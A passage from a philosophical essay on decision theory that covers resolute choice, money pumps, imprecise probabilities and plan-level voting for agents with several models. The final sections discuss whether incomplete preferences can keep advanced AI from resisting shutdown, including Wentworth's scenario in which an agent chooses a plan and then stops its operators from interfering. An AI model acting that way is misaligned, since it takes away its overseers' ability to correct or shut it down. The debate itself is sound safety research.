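Gustafsson thinks resolute choice seems plausible only until someone spells out how it works. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions and rejects them all as replies to money pumps. Most of the discussion concerns the job candidate with cyclic preferences, who plans to refuse all three of the dean's offers and keep the full professorship without paying, but will prefer the assistant post when the last offer comes.

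On the Counter-Preferential Approach, the candidate refuses the assistant post anyway. Gustafsson objects that a person's preferences should already reflect everything they care about, so acting against those preferences is irrational. One might reply, in the spirit of Gauthier's test, that keeping to the plan is better than never having made it. But at the last offer, the candidate's alternative to keeping to the plan is taking the assistant post, which they prefer.

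On the Revision Approach, adopting the plan changes the candidate's preferences so that the full professorship now comes first. Rabinowicz interprets McClennen similarly in *Money Pump with Foresight*. Gustafsson answers that if the candidate has to give up the cyclic preferences to avoid exploitation, this is evidence that those preferences were irrational. He also argues that the original problem does not include the option of revising one's preferences, and that a new version could include it at a prohibitive cost.

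Under the Constraint Approach, a candidate who has adopted the plan can no longer depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people who make plans still seem able to break them. He adds that binding oneself to a plan is another extra option. Rabinowicz had already rejected a similar complaint about resolute choice in general. He argued that a resolute agent must still decide at each step whether to continue, so letting it follow a plan does not change the problem.

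The Second-Order Approach leaves the candidate's ordinary preferences unchanged but adds a higher-level preference for being steadfast, which outweighs them. According to Gustafsson, a second level is unnecessary because the axioms of expected utility apply to a person's overall preferences, which already include any concern for keeping commitments.

The Fine-Grained Approach includes in each outcome whether the agent kept to the plan. The candidate prefers "the full professorship, having kept to my plan" to "the assistant post, having broken it". Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about keeping to a plan for its own sake. The candidate's reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply at the last offer, and having adopted it is not a further reason to keep to it.

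The Conservative Approach lets an agent leave its plan only for something it prefers. This does not help the candidate, who prefers the assistant post. But if rationality requires the approach, it blocks the Precaution pump against the farmer, who can plan to keep A and refuse all four offers. At the fourth offer, she has no preference between A = (10, 4) and B-minus = (3, 9), so she keeps A. Gustafsson again objects that her reason for ruling out B-minus, that she could have had B, no longer applies.

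### Why keeping the plan never overrides a unanimous preference

The first five approaches are attempts to explain how an agent can keep to a plan that it would otherwise prefer to leave. The farmer doesn't need them if she starts with an undominated plan, updates every model by Bayes' rule, and keeps the same set of models. Under those conditions she never comes to prefer a different continuation.

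The argument for the farmer with a weather report, who could always continue with an undominated plan, holds generally. Let F be her plan, h a situation that she may reach by following it, to which every model gives a positive probability, and G a plan that differs from F only in what it does in h. If G's continuation in h is better under every updated model, then for every model p

E_p[u(G)] − E_p[u(F)] = p(h) · (E_p[u(G) | h] − E_p[u(F) | h]) > 0.

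G would therefore have been better than F under every model from the start, which contradicts the assumption that F was undominated.

Keeping to a bad plan can mean acting against a unanimous preference. Suppose the farmer plans to keep A whatever the seasonal report predicts, although a dealer will afterwards exchange A for B for a fee of 1. If the report is right 90 per cent of the time and predicts a dry season, both forecasts will favour the exchange. But even before the report arrived, both forecasts favoured planning to exchange after a dry report, so her mistake was to adopt a dominated plan. If the report were right only 60 per cent of the time, her forecasts would still disagree after a dry report, and she could keep A without acting against a unanimous preference.

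The job candidate has no undominated plan to choose at the start, because their preferences form a cycle and they prefer some other post to each one. To keep the full professorship without paying, the candidate must turn down the last offer despite preferring it.

Some agents with complete and transitive preferences, such as the agent that weights outcomes by their rank, have the same problem. The proof requires that improving one branch of a plan improves the expected value of the whole, and this can fail for agents that do not maximise expected utility. Resolute choice is therefore harder for these agents, the ones McClennen wanted to help, than for the farmer.

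Only Gustafsson's objection to the Conservative Approach applies to an agent with unanimous preferences. For her, that approach is Bewley's inertia rule with the plan as the status quo, since she leaves the plan only for something that is better under every model. As with the memory rule, the proof shows only that she can keep to her plan without going against her preferences, so Gustafsson can accept the proof and still say that she may take B-minus at the fourth offer.

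### When every model favours leaving the plan

The formula uses the same probability of reaching h for both plans, so it assumes that this probability does not depend on what the agent plans to do in h. The assumption fails if someone can predict the agent's choices or read its intentions. Gauthier discusses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a donor will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes that you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning that would make you ill for a day. The donor is very good at reading intentions, so the best plan at the start is to drink. By morning he has already paid or not paid, and every model favours not drinking.

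Gauthier would drink the toxin. For a million dollars, it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a time lock set to release the toxin into your mouth at eight, if that were the only way to convince the donor. Deciding to drink is better still, because it spares you the night on the couch. The opposing view is that it is rational to form the intention but not to drink, which may make the intention impossible to form. Gustafsson's objection to the Counter-Preferential Approach applies to drinking the toxin, because drinking goes against a unanimous preference. It also applies to the two neighbours, because the offer of help depends on what the first neighbour intends to do later.

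The proof also compares the farmer's plan only with alternatives that she considered at the start. Suppose she plans to keep A and someone unexpectedly offers her D = (12, 6). Both forecasts favour accepting, and it would be foolish to refuse just because D was not in the plan. The Conservative Approach lets her accept. Gauthier also allows people to change their minds when their situation differs significantly from what they expected, or when their values change.

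Finally, she may stop using one of her models. Suppose she refuses B at the third offer of the Precaution pump and then decides that her first forecast is worthless. Her remaining forecast values A at 4 and B-minus at 9, so she prefers B-minus at the fourth offer. She ends up with B-minus, which is worse than B under both of her original forecasts, although she did not act against her preferences at either offer. Adding a forecast could not have this effect, because if her original forecasts do not all favour leaving the plan, a new one cannot make them unanimous. In this tree she can avoid the problem by retaining just the first forecast, under which keeping A is the best plan.

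Beliefs can also change for reasons other than new evidence. Rabinowicz considers someone who expects that she may become too sceptical about a hypothesis, for example because of brainwashing. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that tomorrow she will give the hypothesis a probability of one half. If that happens, she thinks today, its true chance will be 75 per cent. A bookmaker offers her three deals:

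- today, for 1, a bet that pays 5 if her probability tomorrow is one half;
- today, for 15, a bet that pays 20 if the hypothesis is true, with a full refund unless her probability tomorrow is one half;
- tomorrow, if her probability is one half, to buy back the bet on the hypothesis for 10.

Each deal is fair by her beliefs at the time, but if she accepts them all she loses 1 whatever happens. If her probability changes to one half, she gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the second. Otherwise she loses the 1 she paid for the first bet. A resolute bettor buys both bets and refuses to sell the second one back. But if the bookmaker adds a small bonus to the last deal, she must refuse something she prefers at the time to keep to her plan. Rabinowicz does not think her vulnerability proves her irrational, since someone with good reason to expect brainwashing should not trust her future opinions.

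### Does rationality require resoluteness?

Rabinowicz sees resoluteness as a kind of self-control, which people have to different degrees and can improve with practice. It is often desirable, but Rabinowicz denies that rationality requires it, because whether a decision is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values when making it. An agent that can control its later choices should take that into account, but one that lacks this control can still decide rationally at each moment.

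Rabinowicz compares such an agent to a married couple who own things jointly but trade separately. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. If the couple start with x, a dealer can charge the wife a small fee to swap x for y, then charge the husband to swap y for z, and then charge the wife again to swap z for x. The couple end up with x again and have lost the fees, although neither has cyclic preferences or has traded irrationally. They would do better if they coordinated, but rationality does not require either of them to do so.

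The farmer can keep to her plan more easily than the couple can. Her forecasts and values stay the same throughout, so she never has to give up something she prefers when the time comes to act. On Rabinowicz's view, however, resoluteness is still not a requirement.

Rabinowicz proposed "wise choice", first sketched in 1995, as a compromise between sophisticated and resolute choice. A wise chooser treats a plan as feasible only if it expects to carry the plan out after adopting it, and picks a feasible plan with the best outcome. McClennen discusses the objection that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, and so end up behaving like myopic choosers. Wise choice takes account of this objection by letting each agent judge how far it is true of itself.

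In the dealer's two-swap tree, a farmer who trusts herself to keep B may plan to swap. If she knows she picks on impulse whenever her forecasts disagree, she should keep A. In Hammond's tree, where one path leads to A-minus or B and the other to A or B-minus, an impulsive farmer could end up paying the fee on either path. She can be sure of avoiding it only if she can keep to a plan or follow a rule such as Dynamic Strong Maximality.

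Jaffray proposes a procedure for finding a plan that a person with imprecise probabilities will be willing to carry out. An analyst lists some undominated plans. The person works backwards from the last period and, at each choice point, vetoes any plan whose continuation there falls too far short of the best one still on the list. The more the person is willing to sacrifice to avoid a dominated plan, the larger the shortfall they accept. On reaching the start, they choose the best remaining plan, but there may be none left if they are unwilling to sacrifice enough.

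Jaffray's procedure allows for sacrifices because it assumes the person gives every option a single value and may later value another continuation more highly. If the farmer instead vetoes a continuation only when another is better under every updated forecast, she never vetoes an undominated plan, apart from in the exceptional cases. So she can choose any plan on the list without having to make a sacrifice later, but she still has to trust herself to carry it out.

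## Plans that every model prefers although no single step is approved

A farmer who trusts herself to carry out a plan can use it to make gains as well as to avoid losses. Two trades may together be an improvement under both forecasts even if inertia rules out each one on its own. The best-known example is Adam Elga's pair of bets.

### Elga's argument for sharp beliefs

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Many philosophers think a rational person should then have a range of probabilities, such as 10 to 80 per cent, instead of a single number.

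Elga's two bets can be on any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. In the coin version, bet one loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and bet two wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Suppose someone's probabilities for heads range from 10 to 80 per cent. She knows that both bets are coming, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about the coin between the bets. If the probability of heads is x, bet one has an expected value of 15 − 25x dollars and bet two has an expected value of 25x − 10 dollars.

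| Plan | Value if heads has a 10% chance | Value if heads has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Bet one only | 12.5 | −5 |
| Bet two only | −7.5 | 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 |

Bet one is worse than no bet under the 80 per cent model, and bet two is worse than no bet under the 10 per cent model, so an inertial agent refuses both. Looking ahead doesn't help. If the agent took bet one, it would still refuse bet two, because adding it would reduce the value of the agent's position under the 10 per cent model from 12.5 to 5. The agent can therefore expect to be left with bet one alone, which is worse than no bet under the 80 per cent model.

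Elga's main premise is that a rational agent in this situation accepts at least one bet. An agent with a single probability for heads always does, because the first bet is favourable if that probability is below 60 per cent and the second if it is above 40 per cent. Elga then argues that no acceptable rule for agents with a range of probabilities gives the same result.

A rule that permits anything some model recommends lets the agent refuse both bets. A rule that uses the midpoint of the range, 45 per cent, makes the agent accept both, but also value a ticket that pays $100 on heads at exactly $45. Elga sees no reason why evidence too vague to support an exact probability should support an exact price. The agent could instead narrow its range to fit what it has done, so that refusing bet one leaves it with a range of 60 to 80 per cent and makes bet two attractive. But by the same reasoning,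 putting on a raincoat would make people more confident of rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

The remaining proposals require the agent to fit its second choice to its first, either by keeping to a plan or by avoiding irrational sequences of choices. Elga objects that refusing bet one does not change the payoffs of bet two, which was also the objection to the memory rule. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He concludes that perfectly rational agents have sharp probabilities, a single number for each claim, though people with the same evidence may have different numbers.

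### Replies that keep the range

Several replies combine foresight with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. A maximin agent refuses either bet if it is offered alone. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works out what the agent does if it knows that both will be offered. Once it holds bet one, accepting bet two raises its lowest expected value from −5 to 5, so it will accept. If it has refused bet one, accepting bet two would lower its lowest expected value from 0 to −7.5, so it will refuse. The agent therefore knows at the start that taking bet one will lead to 5 and refusing it will lead to 0, so it takes both bets.

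Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* proves that a maximin agent accepts at least one of Elga's two bets, whatever its range of probabilities, if it knows its own beliefs, remembers its choices and is certain that it will stay rational. It also points out that Elga gives no argument for his main premise. The usual ban on dominated options does not imply that premise, because the agent never chooses directly between taking both bets and taking neither. Bradley and Steele's *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) also argues that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) concedes that maximin escapes his criticism, but notes that it sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid relevant information.

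This does not help an agent that may choose either way when its models disagree, because the agent cannot predict whether it will take bet two. If its second choice does not depend on its first, taking bet one adds (12.5, −5) to whatever follows, so the models still disagree about whether to take it. Chandler shows that such an agent may still refuse both bets. Mahtani argues that any agent with a range of probabilities will bet unstably and unpredictably, which would undermine the maximin reply too.

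Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, proposes Forward Looking, a rule for agents that cannot predict their later choices. If the agent takes bet one, it will end up with both bets or with bet one alone, neither of which is dominated, but if it refuses bet one, it may end up with nothing, which is dominated. The rule therefore requires the agent to take bet one and leaves it free to take or refuse bet two. Like Gustafsson's precautionary rule, it counts a possible bad continuation however unlikely that is, and it does not depend on past choices. If bet two came first, the agent would have to take that one instead.

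Sud proves that the rule always avoids dominated sequences when an agent makes a finite series of two-way choices between bets on a single claim. When the agent has three options at a time, there may be no safe first choice. In Sud's example, a game-show contestant picks one of doors 1 to 3 and then one of doors 4 to 6. Each pair of numbers below gives the winnings if some claim is true and if it is false, and the contestant has no idea how likely the claim is.

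| | Then door 4 (4, −4) | Then door 5 (−4, 4) | Then door 6 (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 (9, 5) | (13, 1) | (5, 9) | (11, 7) |
| Door 2 (5, 10) | (9, 6) | (1, 14) | (7, 12) |
| Door 3 (8, 7) | (12, 3) | (4, 11) | (10, 9) |

Choosing doors 2 and 6 is better than choosing 1 and 5 or 3 and 5, and choosing 1 and 6 is better than choosing 2 and 4. Every first door can therefore lead to a dominated result, and the contestant's beliefs don't rule out any of the three doors at the second stage. *The Best Laid Schemes of Mice and Me* describes another failure, in which the agent's evidence changes during a sequence of three bets.

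Two other replies make the agent's choices consistent across the sequence. Seamus Bradley (not Richard Bradley, who proposed strong maximality) compares them with Sud's in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (2018). Sarah Moss suggests that an agent identifies with one of its models, acts on it, and rarely switches to another. The agent will then normally use the same model for both bets, and refusing both is not best under any single model. Susanna Rinard holds that when models disagree about a bet, it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse it. Refusing both bets is still definitely impermissible, because it is impermissible under every model.

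*How to be imprecise and yet immune to sure loss* discusses a similar idea from Richard Bradley, in which an agent adopts a precise probability function when it has to decide and drops it afterwards. The danger is that the agent may adopt a different function each time. If it used a probability of 80 per cent for bet one and 10 per cent for bet two, it would refuse both.

### Voting on steps and voting on plans

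The designer of an artificial agent with several models has to decide what the models vote on. Under step-level unanimity, every model must approve each single action. Under policy-level unanimity, the agent adopts a plan π in place of its default plan π₀ if and only if

V_p(π) > V_p(π₀) for every p in P,

where V_p(π) is the expected utility of the whole plan under model p. In Elga's case the default is to refuse everything, which is worth 0. Taking both bets is worth 5 under every model, so the agent adopts that plan.

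One reason to vote on whole plans applies even when the models agree. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a shop that can refund a customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back so that staff can inspect it, which costs 2 in shipping. Judged alone, asking for the product back is a loss under any model. It is worthwhile only because of the decision that follows. An agent with a single model could also make the mistake of judging this step alone, and would correct it by looking ahead. Looking ahead is not enough in Elga's case, because a model would still veto the second step when the agent came to it.

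The farmer faces the same problem if she holds A = (10, 4) and a merchant offers to swap it for B = (4, 10) and then to swap B for A-plus = (11, 5). The first swap changes the value of her holding by −6 under the first forecast and +6 under the second, and the second swap changes it by +7 and −5. Each swap loses value under one forecast, but the two together gain 1 under both. An inertial farmer therefore keeps A, while one who applies the unanimity test to whole plans makes both swaps. The dealer's original scheme, which took her through B to A-minus, began with the same swap, so she has to look at where a sequence ends to tell whether it is good or bad.

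Mixing votes on whole plans with votes on single actions is dangerous. Suppose an agent adopts the plan to take both bets and accepts bet one. A safety check then requires every model to approve the next action. Under the 10 per cent model, bet one alone is worth 12.5 and the completed plan is worth 5, so that model vetoes bet two. The agent is left with bet one, which has an expected loss of 5 under the 80 per cent model. That model would have vetoed bet one if the vote had been on that bet alone.

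A dealer can turn this mistake into a money pump. Suppose the farmer approves the plan to swap A for B and then B for A-plus. She makes the first swap but refuses the second, because it would leave her worse off under her second forecast. The dealer now offers to swap B for A-minus = (9, 3) and then A-minus for B-plus = (5, 11), the dry-season crop with a subsidy of 1. She approves this plan too, because B-plus is better than B under both forecasts. She swaps B for A-minus but refuses the last swap, because it would leave her worse off under her first forecast. She started with A and now has A-minus, and the dealer has paid neither subsidy. Inertia alone would have protected her, and so would voting on plans alone.

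If the farmer foresaw the vetoes, she would reject both plans at the start, because she would know that both would stop halfway. A designer who wants the models to be able to halt an agent therefore has to include the halt in the plan they evaluate. In Elga's case, a veto would do no harm if the agent could cancel bet one for free.

### The weights behind an undominated plan

If the agent may randomise between plans, every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of the models' expected utilities. To see why, let Vᵢ(π) be the expected utility of plan π under model i. With n models, each plan is then a point with n coordinates. Randomising between two plans gives any point on the line segment between them, so the points the agent can reach form a convex set.

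Let π* be an undominated plan. The points that are better than π* under every model form another convex set, and the agent cannot reach any of them. Two convex sets that do not overlap can always be separated by a flat surface, which is a line if there are two models. The slope of this surface gives weights w₁, …, wₙ such that

Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ(π*) ≥ Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ(π) for every available plan π.

At least one weight is positive and none is negative. If a weight were negative, we could take a point that is better than π* under every model and raise the corresponding coordinate until the point crossed to the wrong side of the surface. Conversely, any plan that maximises such a weighted sum is undominated, because a plan that was better under every model would have a higher sum.

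Randomisation is essential here. Neither crop beats the new tenant's rent, C = (5, 5), under both forecasts. Yet no weighting of the forecasts favours the rent, because a coin flip between the crops is worth (7, 7), which is better under both.

In Elga's case, let w be the weight on the 10 per cent model and 1 − w the weight on the 80 per cent model. Bet one alone scores 17.5w − 5, bet two alone scores 10 − 17.5w, and both together score 5. Taking both is best if w is between 2/7 and 4/7. The agent should take only bet one above that range and only bet two below it, and refusing both is never best for any w.

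The weights also determine how the agent should respond to what it learns. Let h be an observation to which model i gave probability pᵢ(h), and assume as before that this probability does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The part of the weighted sum that depends on the agent's choices after h is

Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(h) Eᵢ[uᵢ | h],

where Eᵢ[uᵢ | h] is the expected utility, under model i, of the way the plan continues. To maximise the whole sum, the plan must maximise this part. After observing h, the agent should therefore multiply each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to h.

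For example, suppose two partners own the field, and each believes a different one of the farmer's two forecasts. A machine will divide the harvest, which will be worth 10 in any weather, and each partner cares only about their own share. An equal split gives each of them 5. But if the machine gives everything to the first partner after a wet season and everything to the second after a dry one, each partner expects 8. With equal weights at the start, the formula selects this plan. After a wet season the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the first partner gets the harvest. A machine that kept the weights equal would rank every division equally, so it might choose the equal split, which both partners like less than the plan.

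Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives this rule for a machine that acts for two players with different beliefs and utility functions. A policy is Pareto optimal if it cannot be improved for one player without making things worse for the other. Such a policy must use each player's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that player. It must also shift priority over time towards the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

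*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) presents the result as an extension of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which the weights on people's utilities stay fixed. Harsanyi's version holds when everyone has the same beliefs. Each observation then multiplies all the weights by the same number, so their relative sizes do not change.

When an agent's models share one utility function, the shifting weights are Bayes' rule applied to the models, and the agent acts as if it had started with a single set of probabilities. It is reasonable for a model that predicts well to gain influence, but the shift is harder to defend when the models also differ in their values. If one adviser cares more than the other about resting the soil but is worse at predicting rain, each wrong forecast reduces the influence of that adviser's values, although rainfall is no evidence about how much the soil matters.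 The partners, who approved the plan only because they disagreed about the weather, may also object once the season is over, since one of them will get nothing.

### A test with an urn

The weights also bear on an objection that Bradley makes to the rules proposed by Moss, Rinard and Sud. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on blue. It then chooses between a bet on "not blue" and a bet on "not red" for a second draw from the full urn. Each winning bet pays 1. The economist Daniel Ellsberg made choices of this kind famous in 1961. Many people prefer "red" and then "not red", because those bets have known odds.

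Together these two bets are worth exactly 1 whatever the proportion of blue marbles. If less than a third of the marbles are blue, "red" and "not blue" are worth more, and if more than a third are, "blue" and "not red" are worth more. No model strictly favours the popular pair, so the three rules cannot explain a definite preference for it. Bradley considers this a serious fault, since these choices are one of the main reasons for using a range of probabilities.

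Unanimity over plans permits the popular pair, because no other plan is better under every model. But a fair coin flip between the two other pairs is also worth exactly 1 under every model, so if someone added a small bonus to the bet on blue, the flip would be better under every model that gave blue any chance. Bradley thinks that a genuine preference for known odds should survive a small bonus, but it would not survive in an agent that may randomise between plans.

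### How far the approval of a plan reaches

Voting on plans helps only with offers that the agent expects. Sud does not think it irrational to refuse both of Elga's bets if the second comes as a surprise, even though the agent would have done better by taking both. An agent that only suspects a second bet is coming can include that possibility in its plan. Suppose the chance of a second offer is r, and the plan is to take bet one and then bet two if it comes. This plan is worth 12.5 − 7.5r under the 10 per cent model and 10r − 5 under the 80 per cent model, so both approve if r is above one half. If the models disagree about r, only the 80 per cent model's r has to be above one half, because the 10 per cent model approves the plan whatever r is.

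Expected news can also make stopping partway through a plan better under every model. Suppose the farmer approves the two swaps that lead to A-plus, and a seasonal report that is right 90 per cent of the time will arrive while she holds B. If the report predicts a dry season, B is worth about 8.9 and 11.7 under her two updated forecasts, while A-plus is worth about 6.1 and 3.3, so stopping at B is better under both. Her plan was better than keeping A, but it was dominated by the plan to make the second swap only after a wet report, which is worth 11.74 and 11.26. To find a plan that is safe to keep, the agent should therefore check that no other available plan is better under every model, as well as checking that the plan beats the default.

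Once the agent adopts an undominated plan, it has to remember what it originally compared the plan with. After it accepts bet one, stopping would leave it with (12.5, −5), and not every model still prefers completing the plan to that. If the agent checks for unanimity again after each action, with stopping as the default, it will stop before completing the plan, just as it would under step-by-step vetoes. It can safely reconsider the plan if it switches only when every model prefers the replacement to continuing.

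Comparing whole plans can take a lot of computation. Even if the agent learns nothing along the way, 20 offers that it can accept or refuse give more than a million combinations. Fixing the starting weights makes the problem easier, because the agent can then work backwards from the last choice and only has to keep track of how the weights change. Critch's result is a recursion of this kind.

Unanimity does not determine which weights to use, however. Every model prefers many undominated plans to refusing Elga's bets. For example, the agent could take both bets, which is worth (5, 5), or it could take bet one and then use a random device that gives it a 60 per cent chance of adding bet two, which is worth (8, 1). Dynamic Strong Maximality, the rule from *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, also allows the agent to take either bet alone, although each bet alone is a loss according to one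 of the models.

Some methods leave this choice to the designer. *Servant of Many Masters* mentions Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a set of Pareto optimal policies for an agent with several objectives. It also describes an algorithm for several players by Zhang and Shah (2014), which uses a standard of fairness to choose one Pareto optimal outcome. With any method, the agent has to settle on its weights before it acts and then change them only in response to what it observes. If it starts with a weight of 0.2 on the 10 per cent model, it refuses bet one and plans to take bet two. If it then raises that weight to 0.8 without observing anything new, it refuses bet two as well.

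## Whether avoiding bad plans forces preferences to become complete

An agent that picks an undominated plan and keeps to it may act as if it had put fixed weights on its models, and fixed weights rank every pair of options. So perhaps an agent can avoid bad plans only by filling the gaps in its preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps has an incentive to fill them. They are criticizing Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to keep advanced AI systems from resisting shutdown. The proposal fails if the gaps tend to disappear.

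### The pizza contract

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, John and David have to share a pizza, and they value the toppings differently:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with one pizza and get three offers to exchange their pizza for another, chosen at random. Either can veto an exchange. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni. They can therefore end up with mushroom when accepting two offers in a row would have got them pepperoni.

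No utility function describes what the pair will accept, because it would have to give mushroom and pepperoni the same value as anchovy, even though the pair prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they then rank every topping, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

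Whether both gain depends on which offers come. Suppose they get one offer each evening. On 10 evenings they can swap mushroom for anchovy, and on 30 evenings they can swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they accept every offer, John gains 50 but David loses 10, because he gives up his favourite topping 30 times and receives it only 10 times. They can fix this by making the contract random, so that David has a one-third chance of giving up his veto when they sign. On average, they then gain anchovy as often as they lose it, so the net effect is that 10 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and each of them gains 10.

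Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that can rank two options but cannot rank a third against either of them. The farmer is such an agent, and her coin-flipping policy worked in the same way, by turning part of her chance of A-minus into a chance of A. If an agent has no such trio of options, its options fall into groups. It has no preference within a group and prefers everything in a higher group to everything in a lower one, so numbering the groups in order gives a utility function. They conclude that only a utility maximiser's preferences are stable. An agent with other preferences has a reason to commit or modify itself until its preferences are complete.

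### Weaknesses that the post admits

John and David ignore the future when they veto exchanges but plan ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell concede that this is odd, but suggest that it fits cases where something else, such as a designer, evolution or a training process, sets the agent's preferences in advance.

If the pair look ahead while trading, the exchange value of a pizza changes with time and news, so their contract has to be a policy that responds to events instead of a fixed ranking. They can also fail to reach a deal because they disagree about which offers are likely, although people who disagree can bet with each other or trade insurance.

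One reader of the post objected that if both offers arrive in turn on the same evening, the random contract gets the pair from mushroom to pepperoni only one time in three, so they still often miss a sure gain. Wentworth replied that the contract only has to be better than the vetoes, and that a better one may exist. Another reader pointed out that some exchanges can never happen, for example because death is irreversible. Wentworth accepted that the argument is weaker here, since an agent that will never receive a particular offer is indifferent about whether to add a preference that would settle it.

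### Thornley's reply

In the discussion beneath the post, Thornley objects that the argument refutes only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which he calls the myopic veto rule. He proposes the Caprice Rule instead, named after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. It forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. The agent may choose any of the remaining sequences.

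If John and David know that they can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, the Caprice Rule requires them to make at least the first trade. They never end up with mushroom, so the contract would not improve the outcome. If they do not know about the second trade, they may miss out on pepperoni, but they will not realise it and so will have no reason to change their preferences.

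A designer who can see further than the agent might still complete its preferences in advance. Thornley shows that this does not always help. Suppose a short-sighted version of the farmer will face one of two situations, each with a probability of one half. In the first, choosing B would later give her the chance to get A-plus, so choosing A is a mistake. In the second, choosing A would later give her the chance to get B-plus, so choosing B is a mistake. If she chooses A with probability p, her chance of making a mistake is

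0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is, so committing her to one crop achieves nothing. If the first situation has a probability of 60 per cent, committing her to B reduces the chance of a mistake to 40 per cent. To reduce it further, the designer has to make her look ahead, and then she can follow the Caprice Rule.

Wentworth answers that an agent can look ahead without knowing which trades will come, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley replies that the agent can include its uncertainty in the tree. Suppose the farmer thinks that swapping A for B would give her an even chance of getting A-plus later, which she would take. Swapping is then worth (7.5, 7.5). She cannot rank that against A, which is worth (10, 4), so neither swapping nor keeping A is a mistake.

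The same method works for John and David if they agree on the odds. Their random contract is better for both than vetoing, so if they compare whole policies, the Caprice Rule forbids them to go on vetoing. The two sides recommend much the same behaviour here, but disagree about whether an agent that behaves this way still has incomplete preferences. Wentworth suspects that the Caprice Rule completes the agent's preferences one decision at a time. Thornley grants that the preferences may become complete once the agent has faced a wide enough range of choices, but says this could take a very long time or never happen.

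### When trammelling occurs

Trammelling occurs when an agent with preferential gaps comes to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen studies it in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* for agents that follow Dynamic Strong Maximality, the rule that combines looking ahead with remembering better plans.

Petersen borrows a distinction from Richard Bradley. An option is permissible if the agent's preferences and rule allow it, and mandatory if they allow nothing else. The option the agent chooses may be permissible without being mandatory. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict that it will end up there. But this does not show that the mule preferred the hay, since the water was also permissible when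 it set out.

For Petersen, trammelling means that repeated choices shrink the set of permissible options. Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this cannot happen if the agent knows the whole decision tree, including the chance events. Such an agent chooses a plan for every contingency at the start, and anything it must do later is part of that plan. For example, a farmer who swaps A for B must then refuse A-minus, but this doesn't shrink the set, because swapping and keeping B was one of two permissible plans and neither ended with A-minus. Petersen notes that this part of the case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

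Petersen proves results, for trees without chance events, about agents that discover new branches as they go. No trammelling occurs if the new branches lead only to outcomes the agent already knew about, but it can occur if they lead to new outcomes. Suppose the farmer swaps A for B, expecting no further offers, and the dealer then offers A-minus. Because she gave up A, she has to keep B, even though she cannot rank B against A-minus and had no plan about A-minus when she swapped.

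Petersen shows a limit on how complete the agent's preferences can become. Suppose the outcomes divide into comparability classes, so that the agent can rank any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. However the tree grows, the agent's choice stays open among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. This is because the agent may always choose the best outcome in each class, since it can never have given up anything better. If the only outcomes are the six versions of the farmer's crops, with and without the fee or the subsidy, there are two classes, and her choice between A-plus and B-plus stays open.

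This result requires that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. Agents with several models often fail this condition. The farmer can compare the rent with both crops, but she cannot compare the crops with each other. A subsidy of 7 would make A worth (17, 11), which beats B under both forecasts. She can compare two options once one of them becomes good enough, so the outcomes she might meet do not divide into separate classes. The bound suits an agent that still cannot compare two such options however much one improves, which is the kind of agent Thornley's proposal requires.

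### Trammelling at time zero

Wentworth replied that Petersen's argument moves all the trammelling to time zero, when the agent somehow picks a plan. From then on, the agent behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Wentworth says the difference between "mandatory" and "actually chosen" does not matter for shutdown. If one permissible plan ends with someone pressing the shutdown button and another ends with nobody pressing it, the agent may choose either and then stop its operators from interfering.

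Petersen answers that it matters which plans were permissible, because an agent that finds several outcomes permissible does not mind which it gets, and so has no reason to make one more likely than another. Petersen agrees that this is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and relies on the other conditions in Thornley's proposal to rule out interference.

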